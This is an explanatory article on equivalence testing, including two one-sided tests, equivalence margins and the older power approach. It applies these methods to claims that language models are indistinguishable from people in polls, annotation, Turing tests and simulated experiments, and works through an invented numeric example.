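# Equivalence testing for claims that an AI system is indistinguishable from people

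## What is claimed when an AI system is called indistinguishable from people

Equivalence testing is a set of statistical methods for showing that two quantities differ by less than a small amount chosen beforehand. It comes from drug trials, where the maker of a cheaper medicine may need to show that it works as well as the one already on sale. *Multiple testing* (2026) gives an example from food safety, where testers want to establish that a new variety of potato contains about as much of a certain molecule as an existing one.

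Researchers now use language models (programs trained on large amounts of text, which produce text in reply to a prompt) to answer surveys in place of respondents, to label documents in place of paid readers, and to stand in for the subjects of experiments. They would like to say that the model's output is as good as human output, and they tend to call it "indistinguishable".

"Indistinguishable" can mean several things. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, used a sample of 53 studies comparing language models with human subjects to sort the evidence researchers give for treating the two as interchangeable. Some researchers check whether the same effects are statistically significant in both, or whether effect sizes correlate. Others ask human raters to spot the machine's text, or an expert to say whether the results look plausible.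 One group compared a model's internal activity with brain scans. A model could do well on any of these and badly on another, which is why Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, hold that a validation claim must name its target quantity, the number used to compare the AI with people.

### Four claims and their target quantities

**Judges cannot tell the AI from a person.** The Turing test examines this claim. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), a judge chats for five minutes with a person and a machine at once and then picks the human. The machine's win rate is how often the judge picks it, which would be 50% if judges were guessing. Meta's Llama 3.1, prompted to adopt a persona, won 56% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 won 73%. A win rate of 73% means that judges did distinguish the machine from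 the person, but usually mistook the machine for the human. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) uses a classifier as the judge, and counts a generator of synthetic survey respondents as indistinguishable from people when the classifier's AUC is 0.55 or less. AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random synthetic respondent as more machine-like than a random human one, so 0.5 is guessing.

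**The AI's average answer matches.** This claim compares means, or the percentages choosing some option. *How synthetic polling results change based on the AI model* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports a test in which GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 each simulated 6,700 members of Pew's survey panel on a questionnaire that people had answered that January. Among US adults, 69% were dissatisfied with how things were going in the country, compared with 70% in Opus's simulation and 100% in GPT's. On another item, 56% of adults thought that most big issues have clear solutions, compared with 25% for Opus and 57% for GPT. Each model therefore had an item on which someone could have called it indistinguishable from the public, but the average error over the whole survey was 11.4 percentage points for Opus and 13.3 for GPT. Pew acknowledges that newer models may do better.

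Matching the distribution of human answers on every question does not show that the simulated respondents resemble real people. In *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) built a crude generator that draws each answer separately from the human answers to that question. It reproduces every question's distribution by construction, but its simulated respondents hold odd combinations of views. Kumagae and Kaneko measured the distance from each real respondent to the nearest generated one. On the World Values Survey, the 95th percentile of this distance was 16% larger than the 95th percentile of the distance to the nearest other real respondent. All six language models did worse than the crude generator under the main settings.

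**The AI's labels fit into a group of human labels.** This claim is about inter-annotator agreement, which is how consistently several people label the same items. Researchers often measure it with Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would give). He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, replaced one annotator at a time with a model and checked whether the group's agreement changed. The model fit in on a set of film ratings but not on a set of political fact-checks. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports a looser kind of match over 14 studies. In the seven where people agreed better, their average alpha was 0.61, and all but one of the models agreed with people at between 0.47 and 0.64. In the other seven, the human average was only 0.28, and the same models' agreement with people was also lower, at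 between 0.29 and 0.44. Fitting in with a group that scores 0.28 is weak evidence that a model labels as people do, because the people in such a group share little common judgement.

**A simulated experiment gives the human effect.** The quantity to match is the treatment effect, which is the difference in average response between people who received some treatment, such as a persuasive message, and people who did not. In *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) assembled 70 American survey experiments with 119,330 participants and had GPT-4 simulate the answers under each condition. Shao and colleagues report a correlation of .81 between predicted and observed effects across the 156 contrasts on which the original experimenters had hypotheses. That correlation is high, but it does not show that the effects match in size,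 since a model that exactly doubled every effect would have a correlation of 1. The large comparisons that Hullman and colleagues review found that models overestimate human effects on average.

A model that predicts people's answers accurately may still get treatment effects wrong. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) tested three small, now old, models on a climate experiment with 59,508 participants in 62 countries. The models' predictions of individual scores on 100-point scales were off by 24 to 26 points, barely worse than ordinary regression at 23 to 24. Their estimates of the treatment effects were off by about 9 points, compared with a little over 4 for the regressions. Showing the models sample answers from similar respondents brought their predictions closer to people's answers but increased the error in the effects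 in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome.

A model can come close to people's average responses and still miss the effect of a message. Suppose people average 60 without the message and 62 with it, and the model averages 61 both times. Each of the model's averages is off by only one point, but it shows none of the two-point effect.

### An invented data set, and the statistics needed to read it

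The calculations from here on use one made-up example that compares average answers. Six human panels, each a sample of 400 people recruited from one source at one time, answer a single opinion item on a scale from 0 to 100. Their means are 50, 52, 54, 56, 58 and 60. The standard deviation within each panel is 25, so individual answers typically lie about 25 points from the panel's mean. A language model answers the same item 400 times, and its mean is 57.

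To keep the calculations simple, we assume for now that the model's 400 answers are independent of one another and vary as much as people's. Neither assumption can be relied on with a real model. For example, Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026) found that AI respondents were much less varied than human ones.

The panel with a mean of 54 would have had a slightly different mean if another 400 people had been drawn from the same source. Sampling error is how far the mean is off because of who happened to be drawn. Its typical size is the standard error, which for a mean is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people, here 25/√400 = 1.25 points. The standard error shrinks as the panel grows, while the standard deviation, which measures how much people differ from each other, stays near 25 however many of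 them answer.

A confidence interval turns the standard error into a range. Going 1.96 standard errors either way from 54 gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 51.5 to 56.5. The 95% means that if researchers drew many panels from this source and computed an interval from each, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the source's true mean.

The model's mean is 3 points above this panel's. Both means carry sampling error, so the standard error of the difference is larger than either one's:

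√(1.25² + 1.25²) ≈ 1.77

The 95% interval for the difference therefore runs from about −0.5 to 6.5.

The usual significance test starts from a null hypothesis, a claim that researchers reject only if the data are strong enough evidence against it. Here the null hypothesis is that the true difference is zero. The p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as far from zero as the one observed if the null hypothesis were true. People often misread it as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. For a gap of 3 points, p is about 0.09. Researchers conventionally reject the null hypothesis when p is below 0.05, so this difference is nonsignificant, meaning that the data do not rule out a true difference of zero. Against the panel with a mean of 52, the gap is 5 points and p is about 0.005, so the difference is significant.

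Such a test can declare a difference where there is none (a false positive, or type I error) or miss a difference that exists (a false negative, or type II error). The 0.05 threshold holds the false positive rate at 5% but does not limit the false negative rate. Power is the probability of detecting a true difference of a given size. With 400 people and 400 answers, the test would detect a true difference of 5 points about 81% of the time, but a true difference of 3 points only about 40% of the time.

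### Persons, panels and items

The last few paragraphs concern only one source of variation, the differences between people within a panel. It is the easiest to deal with, because a larger panel reduces its effect. A panel of 1,600 would have half the standard error of a panel of 400.

Panels also differ from one another. In the example, the lowest and highest means are 10 points apart, but sampling error accounts for only a point or two in each, so the six sources must be reaching people who answer differently. Larger panels would measure these differences more precisely but wouldn't remove them. Pew notes that two identical surveys, fielded at the same time by the same methods, should agree within known bounds, but panels from different sources don't have that assurance. Jones and Bergen ran their experiment on psychology undergraduates and again on workers from Prolific, a website that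 recruits paid research participants. Llama with its persona prompt won 45% of its games with student judges and 65% with Prolific judges. The prompts differed a little between the two runs, so the difference in judges may not explain the whole gap, but a researcher who used only the students would have reached quite a different conclusion about the model from one who used only the Prolific workers.

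The claim also depends on which items are tested. Opus missed the American public by 1 point on one of Pew's questions and by 31 on another, and more respondents to the first question would not have revealed the miss on the second. Hullman and colleagues cite Clark's 1973 argument that the materials in an experiment are a sample too, since researchers nearly always want to generalise to other materials of the same type. The invented data set has a single item, so the later calculations cannot support a claim about the model's opinions in general.

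### How small is small enough, and has anyone shown it?

A useful claim that an AI system is indistinguishable from people has to specify the largest difference that counts as negligible, and the data have to show that the true difference is smaller. Requiring an exact match would be too strict, because two panels of people would not match exactly either, and with enough data a test will find a difference between almost any two groups.

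The equivalence margin, written ±δ (delta), is the largest difference in either direction that still counts as negligible. Shao and colleagues set it in advance, based on the intended use, in the units of the target quantity. Someone who only wants to know whether the public leans for or against a policy might accept an error of 5 points on the 0 to 100 scale, but someone tracking a 2-point shift from one year to the next could not. The margin is fixed in advance because a researcher who has already seen a 3-point gap will find it easy to believe that 4 points is negligible.

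The margin does not have to apply in both directions. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) point out in *AltRA-Test* that an equivalence test rejects a model that raises the agreement in a group of annotators, even if the model identifies their common judgement more reliably than a typical person does. That would be a poor reason to reject a model when a researcher only wants good labels, so *AltRA-Test* uses a non-inferiority test, which checks only that the model is not worse than people by more than the margin. Both directions matter for a simulated survey respondent, because a 6-point error in the mean is equally misleading whether the mean is too high or too low.

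An observed difference inside the margin is not enough to show that an AI system is equivalent to people. For example, if the margin is 5 points and the model is 3 points from the panel with a mean of 54, but the interval for that difference reaches 6.5, the true difference could still be larger than the margin. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) explains how equivalence testing reverses the usual hypotheses. The null hypothesis is that the true difference is at least as large as the margin, and the researcher has to find evidence against it. This also swaps the two types of error, so a false positive now means declaring the AI equivalent to people when it is not. A study that is too small to detect much will usually fail to show equivalence.

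## Why a nonsignificant difference does not show that an AI is human-like

Suppose three research teams each compare the model from the invented data set with people from the same source as the panel that averaged 54. All three teams find an average of 57 for the model and 54 for people, with the usual standard deviation of 25. The teams differ only in how many answers they collected.

| Answers on each side | Observed gap | p-value | 90% interval for the true difference |
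|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3 points | 0.59 | −6.3 to 12.3 |
| 400 | 3 points | 0.09 | 0.1 to 5.9 |
| 4,000 | 3 points | below 0.001 | 2.1 to 3.9 |

By the usual convention, the teams with 40 and 400 answers found a nonsignificant difference and could write that the model "did not differ" from people, while the team with 4,000 answers has to write that it did. Yet someone who would accept an error of 5 points should prefer the largest study, because its whole 90% interval (the kind that equivalence tests use) lies below 5. The smallest study does not rule out that the model is 12 points too high.

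Failure to reject the null hypothesis is not evidence that the null hypothesis is true. With 40 answers a side, a gap of 3 points or more would turn up 59% of the time if the true difference were zero, so the data give no reason to doubt zero. But the observed gap is halfway between 0 and 6, so testing the hypothesis that the model is 6 points above people would give the same p-value of 0.59. A team that took this p-value as evidence that the model matches people would have to accept it as equally good evidence that the model is 6 points above them.

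Treating a nonsignificant difference as evidence that a model is human-like gives researchers an incentive to run small, noisy studies. If the model were really 10 points away from people, the gap between the highest and lowest of the six human panels, a study with 40 answers a side would miss the difference more than half the time, and one with 20 would miss it about three times in four. If the model were only 1 point away, a study with 40,000 answers a side would almost always find a significant difference, and the researchers would have to report that the model is not like people. Vague questions and inattentive respondents also make a nonsignificant result more likely, because they make the answers more scattered and so increase the standard error.

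### Why adequate power does not repair the inference

Even when a study's sample is large enough to give it adequate power, a nonsignificant difference is a worse basis for claiming sameness than an equivalence test. Analysts of drug trials used to rely on nonsignificant differences, in what they called the power approach. They tested for a difference of zero between two versions of a drug at the 0.05 level, and declared the versions equivalent if the difference was nonsignificant and the test had 80% power to detect a difference large enough to matter. Schuirmann (1987) compared this method with two one-sided tests, the standard equivalence test, in *A comparison of the two one-sided tests procedure and the power approach*. He found that the power approach did worse, for reasons that the invented data set illustrates.

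If the equivalence margin is 5 points, a test with 400 answers per group has 81% power to detect a difference of that size, which meets the usual requirement. The observed gap of 3 points is nonsignificant. Under the power approach, the model would therefore count as equivalent to people, even though the 90% confidence interval extends to 5.9 points, beyond the margin.

Under the power approach, a model that truly differs from people by 5 points has a 19% chance of being declared equivalent, because the test misses a difference of that size 19% of the time. Researchers normally limit false positives to 5%, and nothing about this situation justifies a looser standard.

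Requiring 95% power would lower the false positive rate to 5%. In the example, that takes about 650 answers per side. But the power approach would still get harder to pass as the data improve. The next table gives the largest observed gap each method would accept, again with a margin of 5 points.

| Answers on each side | Largest gap the power approach accepts | Largest gap two one-sided tests accept |
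|---|---|---|
| 400 | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| 650 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 1,600 | 1.7 | 3.5 |
| 4,000 | 1.1 | 4.1 |

With more data, the largest observed gap that can pass an equivalence test moves closer to the margin, because sampling error is smaller. Under the power approach, the largest gap that can pass shrinks towards zero, because even tiny differences become significant. If the model's true distance from people were 2 points, well inside the margin, then with 4,000 answers a side it would fail about 95% of the time under the power approach and almost never with two one-sided tests.

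The power approach seems easier to pass at 400 answers, but that is not necessarily an advantage. In Schuirmann's comparison, it was better at recognising equivalent drugs only when it also passed nonequivalent drugs more than 5% of the time.

Some researchers instead calculate power after the study, using the observed gap as if it were the true difference. This adds no information, because the p-value already determines the calculated power. A p-value of exactly 0.05 always gives a power of about 50%, and any nonsignificant result gives a lower one.

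*When Top-k Truncation Is Not the Bottleneck* reports equivalence tests of whether certain technical settings alter measurements of a language model's confidence in its answers. One setting was the number of candidate words for which a provider reveals the model's probabilities. Changing it shifted a measure of the gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy by at most 0.00006, and the equivalence test passed with a margin of 0.02. Three other pairs of settings were compared on 198 difficult science questions, with a margin of 0.015 on a related score, and all three comparisons were inconclusive. In two of them the confidence interval for the difference included zero, so a researcher relying on the usual significance test would have reported "no difference", even though 198 questions were too few to show whether the differences were within the margin.

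### How common the misreading is

Scientists in many fields make this mistake. *Scientists rise up against statistical significance* (Amrhein, Greenland and McShane, 2019) combined earlier surveys of 791 articles in five journals. About half of the articles interpreted a nonsignificant result as showing that there was no effect. *Quantifying support for the null hypothesis in psychology* (Aczel and colleagues, 2018) examined the 2015 abstracts of three psychology journals and found 137 nonsignificant results, 72% of which had been interpreted as showing that the effect was absent. The two figures are not directly comparable, since the first counts articles and the second counts individual results.

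A nonsignificant result is a poor reason to conclude that an effect is absent, but the conclusion could still be correct. Aczel and colleagues therefore reanalysed the results with Bayes factors, which measure how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another does. Fewer than 5% of the results gave strong evidence for the absence of an effect, so in most cases it remained unclear whether there was one.

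There appears to be no count of how often papers comparing language models with people make this error, and the figure from psychology may not apply to them. Some of these comparisons use thousands of answers, which makes a nonsignificant difference unlikely, while others are very small. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, tested whether a writing assistant learned people's preferences from their edits to its summaries. They write that a test of one version of the assistant, with nine people, "clearly showed no significant improvement". With so few people, an improvement would have to be around 0.9 standard deviations for the test to detect it 80% of the time, so all the test clearly showed is that the p-value was above 0.05. Gröner and Chiou do not argue from this result that simulated participants are like people. They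 found several differences between the two, and they decline to treat these as evidence for or against simulation in general.

Hullman and colleagues describe a similar error. Some researchers treat raters' failure to spot the machine's text as evidence that the simulation is valid. But raters can miss a real difference, especially if the study uses few raters or they don't try hard.

### Passing a Turing test by not differing from chance

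In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) ran an earlier, simpler version of their three-party test. The models are now several generations old, so the results are out of date, but the paper's argument for a pass is still instructive. Each judge chatted for five minutes with a single partner, either a person or a program, and then gave a verdict. The 500 participants were split into five groups, one of which played the human partners, so each kind of partner faced about 100 judges.

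Judges called GPT-4 human 54% of the time, which was not significantly different from 50%. Jones and Bergen had predicted that judges would do no better than chance at identifying it. But the 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) ran from 44% to 63%, so the true rate at which judges correctly identify GPT-4 could plausibly be as high as 56% or as low as 37%.

Jones and Bergen note that a result can be indistinguishable from chance because the experiment was underpowered or because the judges were guessing at random. They therefore included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, and counted GPT-4 as passing only if the experiment could show that ELIZA failed. Judges called ELIZA human 22% of the time, significantly below chance. They were fairly confident when they called GPT-4 human, at 73% on average.

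The ELIZA comparison rules out the possibility that judges would have accepted any program, which is a common objection to Turing tests. However, it shows only that the experiment could detect a shortfall of 28 points. With 100 judges, the experiment would have had about a 17% chance of detecting the smaller shortfall of a machine whose true rate was 45%.

The comparison with real people is a bigger problem for the paper's title. Judges called actual humans human 67% of the time, significantly more often than GPT-4 (p = 0.017). A judge who met equal numbers of people and GPT-4 chats would therefore be right about 67% of the people and 46% of the machines, or about 56% overall, which is modest but better than guessing. Comparing GPT-4's 54% with 50% does not reveal this because the judges leaned towards calling their partner human. Jones and Bergen do give the human figure in their abstract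 and say there that GPT-4 lagged behind it. The 54% figure is also informative about whether someone who meets GPT-4 online is likely to notice, whatever the figure for people may be.

The three-party test avoids the problem of judges who lean toward answering "human" or "machine", because each win for the machine is a loss for the person. If the machine is chosen as often as people are, it is chosen at the rate of chance, which is 50%. When Llama wins 56% of its games, the people it is compared with win 44%.

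The study has since appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, with nearly 500 participants. *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, UC San Diego's summary of the published version, describes Llama's 56% win rate as "statistically indistinguishable from the humans it was compared against". A machine passes the test if judges can't reliably pick out the person, so it fails only if its win rate is significantly below 50%. GPT-4.5's win rate of 73% was significantly above 50%, so only the claim that Llama passed depends on a nonsignificant difference.

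How close to even would a researcher have to show that Llama was? Suppose any win rate between 40% and 60% counts as close enough. If the observed rate is 56%, an equivalence test needs a little over 400 games to show that the true rate is within that range. But with 400 games, 56% is significantly different from 50%, with a p-value of about 0.02. It stops being significant only below about 270 games. So any study small enough for Llama's 56% to be "statistically indistinguishable" from an even contest is too small to show that the contest was within 10 points of even. (This treats the games as independent. Judges who play several games make the data somewhat less informative than that.)

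The rule also makes it easier for a losing machine to pass in a small study. A machine that won 45% of its games would pass if it played 200 of them and fail if it played 500. An average near 50% can also come from two groups of judges whose results depart from it in opposite directions. In the runs described earlier, Llama won 45% of its games against student judges and 65% against Prolific workers, and 56% is close to the midpoint. The UC San Diego researchers suggest that students may have done slightly better because they could ask about campus life and other experiences they shared with the human witnesses.

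The differences that the study did find are a good defence of it. Judges chose ELIZA as the human 23% of the time and GPT-4o 21%. When Llama and GPT-4.5 had no instructions to adopt a persona, judges chose them only 38% and 36% of the time. The judges were plainly paying attention, and they could often identify a machine that had not been given a persona. The researchers also repeated the experiment with 15-minute conversations. Together, these results are strong evidence that GPT-4.5, when well prompted, can persuade judges that it is the human. For Llama, they support the weaker claim that judges were not much better than chance at telling it from a person.

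### Similar accuracy without similar judgement

The judges can be machines. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to decide whether the witness in each of 500 transcripts of earlier Turing tests was a person or a program. They also asked 109 students to judge 50 transcripts each. The students were right 48.6% of the time and GPT-4 was right 36.4% of the time.

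Rathi and colleagues report "no statistical difference in accuracy" between the students and the AI judges, but a gap of 12 points is hard to describe as similar accuracy. The printed p-value of 0.81 also appears to be a misprint, because the paper's z-score of 1.75 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.08. The difference is nonsignificant either way, but a reader who sees 0.81 will think the two were much closer than they were.

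Even if GPT-4 and the students had been equally accurate, that would not have shown that GPT-4 judges as people do. Two judges who are each right half the time could agree on every transcript or on none. With accuracies of 48.6% and 36.4%, agreement could be anywhere from 15% to 88%. The students and GPT-4 agreed on 56% of verdicts, only slightly more than the 50% or so expected if their verdicts were independent. They also made different mistakes. The students recognised real people as human 58% of the time, compared with 35% for GPT-4.

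Rathi and colleagues reasonably conclude that the students' errors and GPT-4's were not correlated, and they do not claim that GPT-4 is a human-like judge. They are less careful with a follow-up experiment, in which GPT-4 read 50 transcripts in sequence, as the students had, and its accuracy rose to 58%. They describe this as almost exactly matching the students' 58.2%, but that figure is how often the students were right about the human witnesses. The students' overall accuracy was 48.6%. Even if 58.2% were the right comparison, the close match would mean little, because 58% of 50 transcripts is 29 correct verdicts, and the 95% interval around it runs from about 44% to 72%.

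### Indistinguishable from a random person

In *A Turing test of whether AI chatbots are behaviorally similar to humans*, Mei and colleagues (2024) had chatbots fill in a personality questionnaire and play economic games that measure traits such as trust and fairness. They compared the results with those of tens of thousands of people from more than 50 countries and concluded that ChatGPT-4's behaviour was "statistically indistinguishable from a random human".

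We learn very little about people in general from one person drawn at random, because people differ so much. In the invented data set, a model that answered 70 every time would be 16 points above the panel's mean of 54. No individual answer would look strange, though, since about half the people in the panel would also be at least 16 points from the mean. A researcher would have almost no chance of noticing the problem by comparing one model answer with one human answer, but would notice it immediately by comparing the averages.

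The test, as Hullman and colleagues describe it, also favours typical answers. It repeatedly draws one response from the model and one from a person, and checks which is more likely under the distribution of human responses. Suppose 60% of people in some game split a sum of money equally and the other 40% make various other choices. A program that always splits equally would tie when the person does the same and win the rest of the time. It would do better in the test than people do, while showing none of the variety in their behaviour.

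Mei and colleagues are open about this. They add in their abstract that the chatbots' behaviour often differed from average and from the most common human behaviour, and tended to be more altruistic and cooperative. "Not out of place among humans" is a fair summary of the finding. Citing the paper without the word "random" is misleading, because "statistically indistinguishable from humans" sounds like a claim about averages or whole distributions, and the chatbots differed from humans on those.

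### Observational equivalence in labelling

Nakamura, Tan and Yean make the largest claim of this sort about labelling in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. They begin with the agreement rates described earlier: in the more reliable studies, an average alpha of 0.61 among people and 0.47 to 0.64 for all but one of the models. They call these rates comparable and say that the rates establish an observational equivalence.

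Nakamura and colleagues don't state how far below 0.61 a model could fall and still be comparable. They set no margin and report no equivalence test, either in the main text or in the appendices on validation, robustness and statistical bounds. This matters for the models at the bottom of the range, which fall 0.14 short. Elsewhere, the researchers compare the models with paid crowd workers on smaller samples of 20 texts from each study. The models' average alpha with the human coders was 0.33, and the crowd workers' was 0.20. Nakamura and colleagues call this gap of 0.13 substantial. The two comparisons use different samples, and the smaller one deliberately includes a higher proportion of difficult texts, so the two gaps can't be compared exactly. Still, it is awkward to call a gap of 0.13 substantial while treating a model that falls 0.14 short as comparable.

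The crowd workers are useful here, as ELIZA was in the Turing tests, because they show that the method can identify a group of annotators who agree less well with the human coders. But the 95% interval for the gap of 0.13 ran from 0.03 to 0.23, so a comparison of this kind is uncertain by about 0.1 in each direction and could not establish that a model was within, say, 0.05 of people.

An appendix contains a plainer case of the error. The three human coders were the paper's authors, who are not specialists in all 14 topics, so they checked their labels against those of the original researchers in three studies. They found no evidence that they disagreed with the original researchers more than with one another, and took this as support for using their own labels as the benchmark. They needed to show that any extra disagreement was small. In their defence, the estimated differences were nearly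 zero in three of the four comparisons, and in the fourth they agreed with the original researchers more than with one another. Those estimates are reassuring, but comparing intervals with a margin would have given better evidence than the absence of a significant difference.

Nakamura and colleagues also have a stronger reply to the whole objection. Besides citing agreement rates, they argue that people and models find the same texts difficult. To test this, they set aside one of the three human coders at a time and sorted the texts by whether the other two agreed. In the more reliable studies, the models matched the coder set aside on about 89% of the texts where the other two agreed and 66% of the texts where they disagreed. The models also disagreed with one another far more on texts that people disagreed about. Subject specialists who labelled some of the texts agreed with one another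 93% of the time where the models were nearly unanimous, but only 60% where the models were most divided.

In one study, researchers rewrote the coding instructions to make the categories clearer. Agreement among the three human coders rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent models reached agreement of 0.54 to 0.64 with them. Two of the weaker models got worse.

These patterns are better evidence than a nonsignificant difference because each of them could have failed to appear. If a model's mistakes had nothing to do with what makes a text ambiguous, it would have disagreed with people about equally often on easy and difficult texts. A small or noisy study would have made the patterns harder to find, so collecting less data would not have helped show that the model is human-like.

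A model can have difficulty with the same texts as people without being equivalent to them. For example, a model could label the easy texts correctly but label every borderline case "yes", where people are split. It would disagree with people mainly on the texts that divide them, as Nakamura and colleagues found, but it would produce too many "yes" labels overall. Nakamura and colleagues also reanalyzed United Nations speeches to see which countries present climate change as a security threat. They reviewed 200 passages and judged 24 to be ambiguous. Different defensible labels for the ambiguous passages could reverse the direction of an estimated difference between groups of countries. A model that consistently favored one label on such passages might therefore change a study's conclusion while agreeing with each human coder about as well as the coders agreed with one another.

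Nakamura and colleagues advise researchers to exclude any model whose agreement with people is "substantially below" the agreement among people. This rule is sensible, but it needs a numerical threshold. If a researcher decided before collecting any labels that a shortfall of 0.05 in alpha was acceptable and one of 0.10 was not, the data could show that a model was good enough, that it was not, or that there were too few texts to tell.

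## Two one-sided tests, step by step

Once a researcher has fixed a margin, the standard way to test for equivalence is two one-sided tests, or TOST. The researcher tests whether the model could be too far above people, tests separately whether it could be too far below them, and declares equivalence only if the data rule out both.

### The hypotheses and the decision rule

Write θ for the true difference between the model and people, d for the observed difference, SE for its standard error and ±δ for the margin. TOST has two null hypotheses:

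- θ ≤ −δ: the model is below people by at least the margin.
- θ ≥ +δ: the model is above people by at least the margin.

If both are false, the true difference lies inside the margin. Each null hypothesis has a test statistic, which counts the standard errors between the observed difference and one edge of the margin:

z(low) = (d + δ) / SE

z(high) = (d − δ) / SE

At the 5% level, the researcher rejects "too low" if z(low) is above 1.645, and rejects "too high" if z(high) is below −1.645. A normally distributed estimate lands more than 1.645 standard errors above its true value 5% of the time. For small samples, the cutoff is slightly larger and comes from the t distribution. Equivalence requires both rejections, so the overall p-value is the larger of the two tests' p-values.

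In the invented data set, the model averages 57 and the panel 54, with 400 answers on each side and a standard error of 1.77. With a margin of 5 points, z(low) is 8/1.77, or about 4.5, so the model is clearly not 5 points too low. But z(high) is −2/1.77, or about −1.1, with a p-value of 0.13. We cannot rule out that the model is 5 points too high, so the result is inconclusive.

With 4,000 answers on each side and the same gap of 3 points, the standard error falls to 0.56 and z(high) becomes −3.6, with a p-value of about 0.0002. The model now passes the equivalence test. It is also significantly different from people, because 3 points is more than five standard errors from zero. The two results are compatible because the model is higher than people, but by less than 5 points.

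### Why a 90% interval goes with a 5% error rate

A researcher can get the same verdict from a confidence interval. The statistic z(high) is below −1.645 exactly when d + 1.645 × SE is below δ, and z(low) is above 1.645 exactly when d − 1.645 × SE is above −δ. The 90% confidence interval runs from d − 1.645 × SE to d + 1.645 × SE, so a model passes exactly when the whole interval lies between −δ and δ. With 400 answers the interval runs from 0.1 to 5.9 and extends beyond the margin, but with 4,000 it narrows to 2.1 to 3.9 and lies entirely inside.

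Each test can run at a 5% error rate, rather than 2.5%, and the combined error rate will still be at most 5%, not 10%. Suppose the model is truly 5 points above people, so that declaring equivalence would be a mistake. To make that mistake, the researcher has to reject "too high", which happens 5% of the time, and also reject "too low", which can only make the mistake rarer. The two error rates don't add up because the model can't be 5 points too high and 5 points too low at once, so at most one of the null hypotheses is true.

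Berger and Hsu (1996), in *Bioequivalence trials, intersection-union tests and equivalence confidence sets*, treat TOST as a type of intersection-union test. The overall null hypothesis is a union ("too low or too high"), and the researcher rejects it only after rejecting both parts (the intersection). Berger describes the opposite arrangement, the union-intersection test, in *Roger Berger on Stephen Senn’s “Blood Simple” with a response by Senn* (2014). There, a single rejection is enough to reject the overall null hypothesis, so every additional test adds another chance of a false rejection, and each test has to use a stricter level than 5%.

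Berger and Hsu call it a misconception that 5% equivalence tests correspond to 90% intervals in general. The correspondence holds here because the interval leaves 5% in each tail. An interval that left 1% in one tail and 9% in the other would also have 90% coverage, but a model exactly on one edge of the margin could pass 9% of the time. One way to construct a 95% interval that matches the test is to stretch the ordinary 90% interval, if necessary, until it includes zero. For the invented data, this gives 0 to 5.9 with 400 answers and 0 to 3.9 with 4,000.

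TOST is often stricter than its 5% error rate suggests. With fewer than about 136 answers on each side, the 90% interval in the example is more than 10 points wide, so it cannot fit between −5 and 5. A study that small can never declare equivalence, even when it is true, so its false-positive rate is zero rather than 5%. Statisticians, including Berger and Hsu, have devised more powerful tests, but TOST remains the standard and is much easier to explain.

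### From generic drugs to psychology

The makers of a generic drug need to show that it delivers about as much of the active ingredient into the blood as the original. Westlake and Schuirmann developed the two-test approach for this problem in the 1970s and 1980s, and Schuirmann argued for it over the power approach in the 1987 comparison described above. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts two products as equivalent if the 90% interval for the ratio of their averages lies between 80% and 125%. These limits are symmetrical as ratios because 125% is 1 divided by 80%.

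Rogers, Howard and Vessey described equivalence tests to psychologists in 1993. Lakens wrote a primer, *Equivalence Tests* (2017), and then a tutorial with Scheel and Isager, *Equivalence Testing for Psychological Research* (2018). Three of the AI papers discussed below cite Lakens's primer. Psychologists often call the margin the "smallest effect size of interest".

### Combining a difference test with an equivalence test

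The usual significance test and TOST have different null hypotheses, so a researcher can run both. The table shows the four possible combinations of results for a margin of 5 points and the usual standard deviation of 25.

| Difference from zero | Equivalence | Example | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsignificant | Passes | Gap of 1, with 1,000 answers a side | −0.8 to 2.8 | Any difference is under 5 points |
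| Significant | Passes | Gap of 3, with 4,000 a side | 2.1 to 3.9 | The model is too high, by less than 5 points |
| Nonsignificant | Fails | Gap of 3, with 400 a side | 0.1 to 5.9 | The data are too imprecise to settle either question |
| Significant | Fails | Gap of 5, with 400 a side | 2.1 to 7.9 | The model is too high, perhaps by more than 5 points |

In the third row, the interval excludes zero although the difference is nonsignificant. These results are consistent because the difference test at the 5% level corresponds to a wider 95% interval, which for these data runs from −0.5 to 6.5 and so includes zero.

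Failing an equivalence test does not show that the model differs from people by more than the margin. That conclusion requires the whole interval to lie outside the margin. A gap of 7 points with 4,000 answers from each side would meet this requirement, with an interval from 6.1 to 7.9.

*When Top-k Truncation Is Not the Bottleneck* has examples of both kinds of failure. Of its three inconclusive comparisons, the one that changed the model's temperature (a setting for how randomly it picks words) had a confidence interval that excluded zero, so the change evidently had an effect. In other tests, the researchers changed the formula that turns the model's word probabilities into a single confidence score. This shifted the gap between confidence and accuracy by 0.15 to 0.29, far more than the 0.02 margin for that measure, so they could report a difference that plainly mattered.

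### How many answers a study needs

The number of answers required depends on the margin, on how much answers vary, and on how far the model really is from people. For two independent groups of equal size, 80% power requires about this many answers in each:

n = 2σ² × (1.645 + 1.28)² / δ², if the true difference is zero

n = 2σ² × (1.645 + 0.84)² / (δ − |θ|)², if the true difference θ is well away from zero

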